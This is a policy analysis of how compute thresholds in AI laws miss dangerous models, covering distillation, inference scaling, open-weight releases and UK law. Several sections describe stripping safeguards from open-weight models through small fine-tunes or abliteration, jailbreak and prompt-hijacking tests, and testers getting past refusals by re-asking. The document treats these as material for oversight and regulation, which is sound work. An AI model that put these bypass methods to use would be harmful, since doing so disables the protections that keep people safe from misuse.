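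Even the slow estimates pose a problem for legislators. Nearly three years have passed since the Conservative government's February 2024 paper proposed thresholds. A capability that needed 10^26 FLOP then would need about 1.4 × 10^25 now if the compute required halves each year, and less than 2 × 10^23 if it falls tenfold each year.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation further reduces the compute that developers behind the frontier need. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to pass on the skills of R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, to smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 94.3% on MATH, a mathematics test, against R1's 97.3%. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, it scored 62.1% against R1's 71.5%.

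Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on that many tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP by the usual formula. Renting the chips for this would cost roughly $1,000 at the prices in the previous section, on top of what Alibaba had spent on the original Qwen model.

Distillation saves less compute when a model has to be good at everything. The smallest distilled version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. Epoch AI tentatively judges that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad capability severalfold, but probably not tenfold, and that it can save much more on narrow skills. Those narrow skills may matter more for a law about serious harm, because somebody who wants help breaking into a company's network does not need a model that is also good at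 chemistry.

A leading developer can limit distillation by withholding its best models or offering them only to chosen customers, though it then gives up sales. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, of training on the outputs of its Claude models.

### More computation at the time of use

A model also uses computation each time it answers, a process developers call inference, and training thresholds don't count this computation. Since late 2024, developers have built reasoning models that do better when they get more computation at this stage, because they can work through a problem at length or try several solutions.

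To explore the implications for the law, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, used a rule of thumb that counts each tenfold increase in inference compute as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. The rule draws on earlier studies, which found that ten times more inference often improves results about as much as three to ten times more training. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP would need about 27 times more inference to match one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

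The rule holds only up to a point. Many methods of using extra inference reach a plateau, and Ord doubted that a model of GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times more computation. The gains are also concentrated in work whose results the model can check, such as mathematics and programming, and hacking has a lot in common with programming.

Ord argued that if a model is dangerous only with heavy inference, stolen or freely published models are less of a threat, because anyone misusing them has to pay for that inference. The prices in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* weaken that reassurance. In July 2026 AISI ran models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and a full run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese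 model. On average, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger closed model up to step 11 and then stalled, apparently for reasons other than cost.

A law could count inference compute as well as training compute, but the same model could then fall inside or outside the law depending on how somebody used it. As a compromise, Ord suggested a second, lower threshold for models trained to benefit from heavy inference, but thought it would be complicated and give fewer clear lines. *Beyond Training* (2026) keeps training thresholds as a first screen and reviews ways to monitor, verify and control inference separately. Most of that work is still about what is technically possible.

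### Tools and training added later

Developers also improve a model after the main training run by training it further on good examples, giving it tools such as a web browser, and writing agent software that lets it plan a task, act, look at the result and try again. Heim and Koessler cited 2023 studies that estimated such improvements were equivalent to multiplying the original training compute by 5 to 20. By that estimate, improving a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP is like starting with one trained with between 2.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

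Improvements made after the original training run take little compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much as the original run, and 14% in the largest case Heim and Koessler knew of among ordinary models. They recommended leaving it out of the threshold because it used so little compute and because regulators could hardly re-measure a model every time somebody adjusted it. The EU and California count later training anyway, and their approach looks wiser now that developers rely on such training much more. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on later training of a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. But counting later training does not help with agent software, which customers can write themselves without adding to the training total.

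The 2023 figures also predate the first reasoning models. Epoch AI found that, on some tests, the gain from moving to reasoning models was as large as the gain from moving to the Transformer.

### Specialised biological models

A specialised model can be risky with much less compute, because it learns one subject from one kind of data. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, released a model called Evo 2 in 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the formula puts its training compute at about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold and a fiftieth of California's. Biologists use such models to design proteins and stretches of DNA, and the worry is that somebody could use one to make a virus more dangerous. It is hard to know how much a model would help, because that person would still need the laboratory skills to build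 the virus.

The developers of these models need not be rich companies. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. The current laws in the EU, California and New York have nothing similar. Their compute thresholds apply only to general-purpose models, so they wouldn't cover Evo 2 even if its developers had used 10^27 operations to train it. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could be very risky, and leave part of that problem to other kinds of regulation.

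### How far open-weight models lag behind

All these savings help developers behind the frontier catch up. The lag is easiest to measure for open-weight models, since anyone can test them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, identified the first public closed model to match the best open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have had equally good private models before then, so the true lag could be longer.

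Other tests give larger gaps. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones, which suggests that some developers train with the public tests in mind. In July, AISI put the lag in hacking skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also found Kimi K3 well below the newest closed models.

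About half a year after a closed model shows the most relevant dangerous skill, an open-weight model matches it. Whether a compute threshold covers the open-weight model depends on how its developer trained it. Kimi K2.5 was below all three general thresholds for the heavier duties.

### The defence that compute is only a first filter

Heim and Koessler propose using a compute threshold only to identify models for a closer look. Developers above the threshold would notify the regulator and test their models, and the test results would determine which safeguards they need. The EU similarly requires online platforms with 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose, without assuming that every platform of that size is dangerous.

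This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold covers harmless models. If the first duty is only to register, wrongly including a model places little burden on its developer. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) says that some companies will do more paperwork than the regulator intended, but in return the government learns who is building what. The exact threshold also matters less, which weakens Hooker's objection that nobody had justified the number. Heim and Koessler agree with Hooker that existing models already do harm at far lower levels of compute, for example by leaking private data. They think most AI rules, including those on discrimination, privacy and copyright, should not depend on compute at all.

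The defence does not work for dangerous models that fall below the threshold. Closer inspection can exclude a harmless model that the filter caught, but the regulator never inspects a model that the filter missed. Better algorithms, distillation, inference, tools and specialised training all cause the filter to miss dangerous models, because they make models more capable than their training compute suggests. Heim and Koessler propose updating the threshold and adding other measures as the link between compute and capability weakens, which they expected to happen gradually. But the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, only months after their paper. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, frontier capability has since risen by 14 points a year on the index used above, compared with 6 for models that do not reason.

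If a compute threshold is used as a filter, someone also has to inspect the models it catches. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* defends thresholds partly on the ground that governments lack agencies able to judge a model's risks directly. That is less true in Britain than almost anywhere else because Britain has AISI, but AISI cannot require developers to give it access to a model.

Finally, the filter depends on developers reporting their compute honestly. Heim and Koessler hoped that cloud providers could confirm developers' figures without learning their secrets. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that developers may learn to spread one large training run over many small clusters that nobody monitors. The law would still cover the run, because it would use just as much compute, but outsiders would find it much harder to notice.

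### Too many models and too few

A fixed compute threshold errs in opposite directions at once. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models such a threshold would cover. They projected the world's total AI computing, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models for release. They divided that share between large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

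Kumar and Manning's middle forecast was 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306 for the later date. For models above 10^26 FLOP, it was 24 by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028, with a range of 45 to 148 for the later date. The method reproduced the actual counts for 2020 to 2023 within its margins, but this is a weak test because they had used the same years to build it. They counted only well-known models, so the real totals may be higher. They also counted models, not companies, and some of those models will never be on sale in Europe.

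Many models above the threshold will be unremarkable by the time they appear. Training compute at the frontier has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run as large as today's largest will be a twenty-fifth the size of the largest in two years. Better methods also allow runs below the threshold to produce the capabilities that worried the legislature. The regulator's list therefore gets longer but includes a smaller share of the models that can do the harm.

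Legislators can respond by raising the compute threshold, lowering it or tying it to the current frontier. The table assumes that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and that the largest training run uses 10^27. It also assumes that each year better methods cut the compute needed for that capability to a tenth, the largest training run grows fivefold, and chips do 1.49 times as much computation per dollar, as Epoch AI estimates. It uses the rental prices from the previous section.

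| Years from now | Compute needed for the capability | Cost of that training run | A threshold at a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $140 million | 10^26 |
| 1 | 10^25 | $9 million | 5 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 10^24 | $630,000 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 10^23 | $42,000 | 1.25 × 10^28 |

To keep covering the capability, the government would have to lower the threshold every year to the figure in the second column. After three years the law would apply to any firm or university department that could spend $42,000 on a training run, so the threshold would no longer spare small developers. The problem is much smaller if the compute needed only halves each year, because the capability would still need 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP after three years, at a cost of about $5 million. The right policy therefore depends heavily on how fast the compute requirement falls, which nobody knows well.

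Raising the threshold keeps the regulator's work manageable and exempts firms whose models have turned out to be safe. Heim and Koessler think this is right when experience shows that models just above the threshold pose little risk, or when society has learned to cope with them. If neither is true, raising the threshold exempts more of the models that can do harm.

A threshold set relative to the largest models would rise automatically as those models grew. Kumar and Manning found that about 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest one, and that this number would hardly change before 2029. Hooker proposed a similar threshold, covering a set percentage of each year's models, combined with an index of several risk measures. But under a percentage rule, a developer could not be sure whether the law covered its model until it knew what everyone else had released.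 Kumar and Manning avoid this problem by measuring against the largest model that exists at the start of each three-month period.

A moving threshold of this kind would suit a British government that promised to regulate only a "handful" of companies. Kumar and Manning point out that whether it would protect the public depends on whether danger comes from how powerful a model is in absolute terms or from how far it is ahead of the rest. The best argument for it is that defenders can use the leading models first and prepare before the same skills spread. The evidence on that is mixed at best so far. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release.

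## Smaller developers, modified models and open weights below the line

GLM-5.3, the model that turned Firefox's security fixes into attacks, came from Z.ai, a Beijing company. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the company's 2025 revenue at $105 million. A British law aimed at a "handful" of the largest developers could easily miss a company of that size. It would also miss many other developers, most of them harmless, and some of those exclusions would be deliberate.

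### Five example developers

The five developers below are illustrations that resemble real types of organisation, but some of their figures are invented. The revenue test is also invented. It covers any organisation that builds or adapts AI models and took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The $500 million figure comes from California's SB 53, which uses it only alongside a compute threshold.

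Developer A is a large laboratory like OpenAI or xAI. It trained its best model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, and took in $10 billion.

Developer B is a small company with an efficient and capable open-weight model. Its figures are Z.ai's. The company's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), gives 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens, so the usual estimate is:

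6 × (4 × 10^10) × (2.85 × 10^13) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Z.ai is small in compute and revenue, the two measures legislators have chosen, but the stock market valued it at about $65 billion in July 2026.

Developer C, which has revenue of $2 million, downloads B's model, fine-tunes it until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and publishes the result. Such models are common. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites analyses that found numerous open-weight models fine-tuned to do harmful tasks or switch off safeguards.

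Developer D is a grant-funded non-profit laboratory that trains a model on DNA. It resembles the Arc Institute, which used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train Evo 2.

Developer E is a start-up with a chatbot that helps tenants write to their landlords. It trains no models and pays a large laboratory each time a customer uses its model. The European Commission calls firms like this "downstream providers". Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, expected much of Britain's economic advantage in AI to come from specialised development and from applying models to particular uses, the kind of work E does.

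| Developer | Its own training compute (FLOP) | 10^25 threshold | 10^26 threshold | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: large laboratory | 5 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| B: efficient open-weight model | 6.8 × 10^24 | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| C: removes safeguards from B's model | About 10^17 | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| D: biological model | 2 × 10^24 | Outside | Outside | Outside |
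| E: chatbot on a rented model | None | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The choice between the European and American thresholds makes no difference to any of the five. A threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would bring in B, but neither that nor any lower figure would bring in D if the law applied only to general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines say that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to play chess or predict the weather is not general-purpose, and a model that generates DNA sequences seems not to be either.

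B's place in the table is the least certain. Z.ai has since built GLM-5.2 on top of GLM-5 and has not disclosed the training data and methods specific to the newer model, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The EU counts such later training towards the total, so another 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under half of the original total, would have taken GLM-5.2 past 10^25. Outsiders cannot tell whether Z.ai used that much.

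B would also come to meet the revenue test, but slowly. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continued, revenue would reach $840 million in 2028, and a test based on the previous year's revenue would first cover the company in January 2029. By then Z.ai would have been releasing models for almost eight years.

### Who is the developer of a modified model?

Developer B built the model, and Developer C removed the safeguards and published the modified version. If a law puts duties on "the developer", its drafters have to specify which of the two they mean.

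The EU's AI Act does not say when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) pointed out. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes one only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

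For GLM-5, a third of the original compute is about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The modified model has the same number of active parameters as the original, so a modifier would need to train on a third as many tokens, or 9.5 trillion. At the rental prices used earlier, the compute would cost about $3.2 million.

Removing safeguards takes far less. Suppose C writes 100 examples of 1,000 tokens each and trains the model on them five times over, which makes 500,000 tokens:

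6 × (4 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^5) = 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP

C would need about 19 million times as much compute to become a provider. The chip time would cost about 17 cents, though C would have to rent several chips at once to hold the model. C could also avoid training altogether by using a method called abliteration, which finds the pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with refusing a request and deletes it. A rule that counts training compute would count this modification as zero.

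The guidelines have a fallback for modifiers who don't know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it. The threshold is then a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. Strangely, the threshold for modifying a model like GLM-5 is therefore about 70 times higher for somebody who knows its original compute than for somebody who doesn't. C would still be far below the lower threshold.

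The rule also gives an odd result for the largest models. A third of A's compute is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so a company could spend more than $200 million modifying A's model without becoming a provider by this measure. California's law would probably cover that company, because its modification alone would have used more than 10^26 operations.

The Commission set the line this high deliberately, because it wants most firms to be able to build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. It expects few modifications to pass the line at present. Firms whose modifications do pass it have to document only their own changes and new training data, unless the original model posed systemic risk. The Commission made the line relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. This approach makes good sense for a firm that fine-tunes a model on legal documents.

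The guidelines can be read either way on whether C becomes a provider. Removing every safeguard arguably makes a significant difference to a model's systemic risk, however little compute it takes, and the one-third figure is only an indication. But the European Commission also tells firms that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A firm in C's position could reasonably rely on that, though a judge might disagree with both the firm and the Commission.

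The one-third rule depends on someone other than the modifier being responsible for small modifications. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen how a very large modification would change the risk. This implies that the provider ought to foresee small modifications, including the removal of safeguards, and deal with them in its own risk assessment. This works when C modifies an open-weight model from a company above the threshold. But when C modifies B's model, which is below 10^25, neither B nor C is responsible for assessing the modified copy's risks.

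Some developers, however, let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service while keeping the weights themselves. The Commission treats control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who made a modification, so A might well remain responsible for modifications its customers make this way.

### What happens to duties after an open-weight release

Even if a law covered B, most of its duties would be difficult to apply once B had published the model. B would struggle to report serious incidents because it would not see what people did with the model on their own computers. If a safeguard stopped working, B could fix it on its own servers, but anyone who preferred the old version could keep their copy. An order to withdraw the model would not remove those copies either. The Commission expects providers of systemic-risk models to keep reducing the risks for as long as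 the model exists, but an open-weight developer can do that only for the copies it controls. Duties on B would therefore have to achieve nearly all their effect before release.

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. UK AISI and CAISI published the results of their joint tests on the 23rd, which left at most four days before the planned release of the weights. Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from trying to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software, or from attempting offensive operations. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody directed it and gave it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders and no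 penalty for setting off alarms, so the results do not show that it could attack a well-defended network.

Moonshot then published the weights, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported. A frontier law with a compute threshold could have let the British institute delay the release only if Moonshot's training run had met the threshold.

Current rules tend to be lighter for open models. In the EU, the provider of a model below the systemic-risk line does not have to write technical documentation or appoint a European representative if it publishes the model under a free and open-source licence. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive. If that model is below the line, the company has to do little more than adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Commission reasons that publishing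 a model already makes it transparent. That is a fair reason to require less paperwork, but it has nothing to do with whether the model is safe.

*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House's voluntary review of new frontier models exempts open-weight models from American companies. In Britain, by contrast, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November listed "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release" among ten critical gaps in the country's framework.

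### How well safeguards in open-weight models work

CAISI ran the most detailed public tests of a model like B's. It downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers and left the built-in safeguards in place. In one test, it sent the model 30 clearly malicious requests for help with hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

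In another test, CAISI asked GLM-5.2 to work step by step towards an exploit in ten tasks, without giving an openly malicious reason, and it never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models.

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found weaker safeguards in the same model. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test. GLM-5.2 seems to refuse people who say they are criminals, so the two sets of results may be consistent if SaferAI's tasks, like CAISI's ten exploit tasks, included no stated harmful purpose.

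DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused the short hacking tasks that AISI gave it, mostly ones that involved working out how a program works without its source code. The testers got round the refusals by asking again a few times.

All these tests measured how hard it is to misuse a model through prompts alone. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists easier methods for someone who has the weights: undoing the safety training, removing code that blocks harmful uses, or training the model to be better at the harmful task. The November update to the 2025 edition had already found that fewer than 100 examples could reverse the techniques meant to make open-weight models resist such changes.

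Researchers have been trying to build safeguards that survive modification, with mixed results. One approach, unlearning, is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that it tends to hide the knowledge instead. Attackers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the dangerous subject. Even where unlearning works, a user can restore the missing knowledge by pasting it into the prompt. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

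The Singapore paper describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data. The model was more than ten times as resistant to learning that material through fine-tuning as models given safeguards after training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) instead attributes the apparent resistance to how the experiment represented the model's parameters, and suggests that filtering may have little or no effect of its own.

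If filtering works, legislators could require B to do it before release and expect some of the benefit to reach C's copy. If it does not, a duty to "build in safeguards" would give the public very little protection against anyone who wanted to remove them. While this is disputed, writing a law that assumes filtering works would be unwise.

### What smaller developers do before release

Evidence on this is thin and comes mostly from a few Chinese companies near the frontier. According to The Next Web, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without publishing a safety framework for it. The company did not reply to TechCrunch's questions. CAISI compared its results with the developer's where it could, but Z.ai had published scores for coding and other capabilities and none for hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document take over an AI agent. None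 of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded, so a missing score does not always mean a bad result.

The most useful test for an open-weight model is to fine-tune it to be harmful, as an attacker would, and then see what it can do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identified only one frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported doing this before release. That model was gpt-oss, from OpenAI, one of the largest AI developers.

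This test also answers a common objection to evaluating open models at all. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes the objection that officials would test a model with its safeguards on, while criminals would use one with its safeguards off. The danger is real, as Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI found when he asked a modified Chinese model how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic and got an answer. But officials can also test a modified copy, which would show them the worst that a release could do while they could still advise against it. Methods for doing this are not yet very rigorous, and researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning, with less attention to other ways of altering a model.

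Z.ai became more careful in August 2026, when it said that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). No law on frontier models required this, which suggests that some smaller companies also take such risks seriously. But two weeks is short, and the Firefox results came two months later.

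Large developers can have weak safeguards too. Far.ai, another non-profit, found hundreds of jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked on almost any request. Both companies can change their models once they know about a jailbreak, but Z.ai can change only the copies on its own servers.

### The case for leaving smaller developers out

Most small AI firms resemble E or the three-person firm with its legal documents. They could not cause a catastrophe even deliberately, and requiring them to write catastrophic risk assessments would waste their time and the regulator's. Caputo and colleagues argued that duties on the large international companies would help firms like E directly, because they could build on frontier models without worrying about whether those models were safe. This is a good argument for E while A is its supplier, but it would be much weaker if E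 switched to B's model to save money.

A law about extreme risks does not have to deal with every harm from AI. Other laws cover discrimination, fraud and bad advice, and a bill meant to cover everything could end up like the "comprehensive" bill of 2025, which never appeared.

Open-weight models also have benefits that a badly drafted duty could remove. AISI notes that a hospital or company can run one without sending data to the developer, and that no developer can later change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, is impossible without the weights. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a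 hospital can adapt.

Critics of the focus on open weights add that closed models have the same weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment that used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten examples and for less than $0.20. The paper concludes that restricting open release "misses the target". The experiment is a good reason for a frontier law to cover fine-tuning services. It is a weaker reason to ignore open weights, because OpenAI could still monitor, change or switch off the modified model, and nobody can do that to C's.

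One skilled person is enough to make an open model available without safeguards, because once C has published its copy, everyone else can download it with the safeguards already removed. The small number of people who misuse open models therefore offers only some reassurance. *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and says that highly motivated attackers are the concern.

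The strongest argument for leaving B out is that its model is not at the frontier. The most severe result in the joint exploit tests was running arbitrary code on a target. Kimi K3 did this in none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did it in 20 on average. If A's models are always the more dangerous ones, a small regulator should look at them first. But next year B's models will probably have the capabilities that justified duties on A this year, and a law with a fixed threshold would still place no duties on B. Exempting B at that point is reasonable only if hospitals, banks and software companies have used the months in between to protect themselves.

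### Which exclusions are intended

Legislators have left some of these developers out on purpose and others by accident. Ministers may be willing to amend a bill to fix an accidental exclusion, since it is a drafting problem, but they can defend a deliberate one as policy.

The 2024 paper proposed identifying developers by combining compute with test results for dangerous capabilities. Such tests look for abilities like attacking a company network. If the British bill kept the compute threshold but dropped the tests, it would exclude B by accident, for a reason nobody had argued for. In California, the exclusion was closer to a deliberate risk, because legislators wrote that smaller companies might become dangerous but decided to wait.

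A rule written for honest firms leaves C outside. Any compute threshold low enough to cover C would also cover the three-person firm, which used about 2 × 10^20 FLOP on its legal documents, roughly 1,700 times as much as C used to remove the safeguards. To target C, a law would have to refer to what the modification does.

D is harder to classify. The limit to general-purpose models is clearly meant to exclude chess programs and weather forecasting models. It also excludes models that could help someone alter a virus, even though President Biden's order had treated biological models separately. It is not clear from the laws whether legislators considered these models and left them to other rules, or did not think of them.

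The 2024 paper left the treatment of open-weight release unsettled in Britain too. The White House's exemption seems deliberate, but its reasons are hard to judge because, according to Hess, it has no current plans to publish the framework.

E is outside the bill because ministers want it to be. If its chatbot gives a tenant bad advice, other laws may apply regardless of how much compute anyone used.

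## Downstream uses: what existing law and the 2026 cyber bill reach

Suppose Developer E's chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that she can stop paying rent until her landlord fixes the boiler. She takes the advice, and the landlord begins to evict her. A frontier law would not cover this case, but several existing laws might. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a peer's question to the government about AI and cyber threats in February 2026. The minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that data protection, competition, equality and online safety rules already applied to AI systems.

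Most of these laws apply to a firm because of what it does, such as hiring people or selling to the public, and its size matters little. None of them applies based on how much compute went into a model. They therefore cover far more firms than a compute threshold would, though each has its own gaps.

### General laws on using AI

Data protection law applies to almost any organisation that handles information about identifiable living people. E's chatbot collects names, addresses and rent arrears, so E needs a lawful reason to use them, must tell tenants what it does with them and must keep them secure. If software alone makes a decision with serious effects, such as refusing a loan, the person can ask for a human to review it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 let firms make more decisions this way but kept that safeguard. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever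 is higher. Organisations with fewer than 250 staff can sometimes keep fewer records, but a three-person firm otherwise has much the same duties as a bank.

Data protection law doesn't help much with the bad advice, because a false statement about rent law is not information about the tenant. It also hardly applies to a model that writes exploits or designs proteins, since that work may involve no personal data.

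The Equality Act 2010 bans employers, landlords and businesses that serve the public from discriminating on grounds such as sex, race, disability and age. It also bans rules that look neutral but put one group at a disadvantage, unless the organisation can justify them. An employer can therefore break the law by relying on a biased shortlisting tool, even if it doesn't know about the bias, and small employers are not exempt. But applicants usually have to bring the claim themselves, and a rejected applicant may never learn how the tool scored other people. The Act also tends to hold only the employer liable, which was DSIT's point about Ms Smith.

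Consumer law comes closest to covering the tenant's problem. If she paid for the chatbot, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 entitles her to digital content of satisfactory quality and services provided with reasonable care and skill. E would face greater legal risk if it had advertised the chatbot as being as good as a solicitor, because the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading claims. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. These duties apply to traders of every size. Consumers have much less protection if the chatbot is free, and a business that buys an AI tool has to rely mainly on its contract.

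Product safety law fits AI less well, because Parliament wrote it for physical things. The General Product Safety Regulations 2005 bar companies from selling unsafe products to consumers. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets people claim for injuries from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. A toy robot with a language model inside would fall under both, but a chatbot on a website probably falls under neither, since the 1987 Act defines a product as goods or electricity. Software that diagnoses disease, however, counts as a medical device, so even a very small developer has to meet the requirements for medical devices before selling it.

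In some industries, regulators add to these general laws. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the regulator's expectations for AI agents in financial services, and addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. That is sensible, since a bank may buy its agent from a software company. But the authority has much less power over a company that does not need its permission to trade.

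All these laws work best when somebody has suffered a definite loss, knows about it and can find the organisation responsible. They would do little about an attacker who used an open-weight model to shut down a city's water supply. A fine on the water company would not restore the supply, and few of the people affected could expect to recover anything from the attacker. This is the best reason for a separate law that applies before a model is released.

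### Chatbots and the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires search engines and services where users share content, such as social networks, to assess and reduce the risk of illegal material. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small forums have these duties too, although the largest services have additional ones and Ofcom asks less of small, low-risk services in its codes.

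Parliament wrote the Act with social networks in mind, and it left a gap for chatbots. A chatbot is covered if it searches the web or lets users share its output with other users. A chatbot that only talks to one user in private may not be covered unless it produces pornography. E's chatbot would probably not be covered.

The gap became a political problem in January 2026, when people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of women and children from ordinary photographs. Ofcom could investigate X, a social network under the same ownership, because many of the images appeared there. But it said it could not investigate xAI over images made with the standalone Grok service, because of the way the Act treats chatbots. The Act did not cover part of what xAI did, even though xAI is one of the largest developers in the world by any compute threshold.

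In February the government promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law that spring, lets ministers do this by regulations. The duties will apply to private one-to-one chatbots only once ministers make the regulations, which could cover a start-up's chatbot as easily as xAI's.

### Offences aimed at tools

The Crime and Policing Act also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to make sexual abuse images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Ministers decide when many of the Act's provisions start, so an offence may take effect some time after Parliament approves it.

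The offence covers tools of any size. Somebody could commit it with a small file, made overnight on a home computer, that changes what a general image model will draw. The law depends on what a person made or adapted the tool to do, so the developer of the general model is not guilty merely because other people can misuse it. Testing whether a model can produce illegal images used to be legally risky, because the test itself could produce one. The Act therefore lets ministers authorise developers and child-protection organisations to run such tests.

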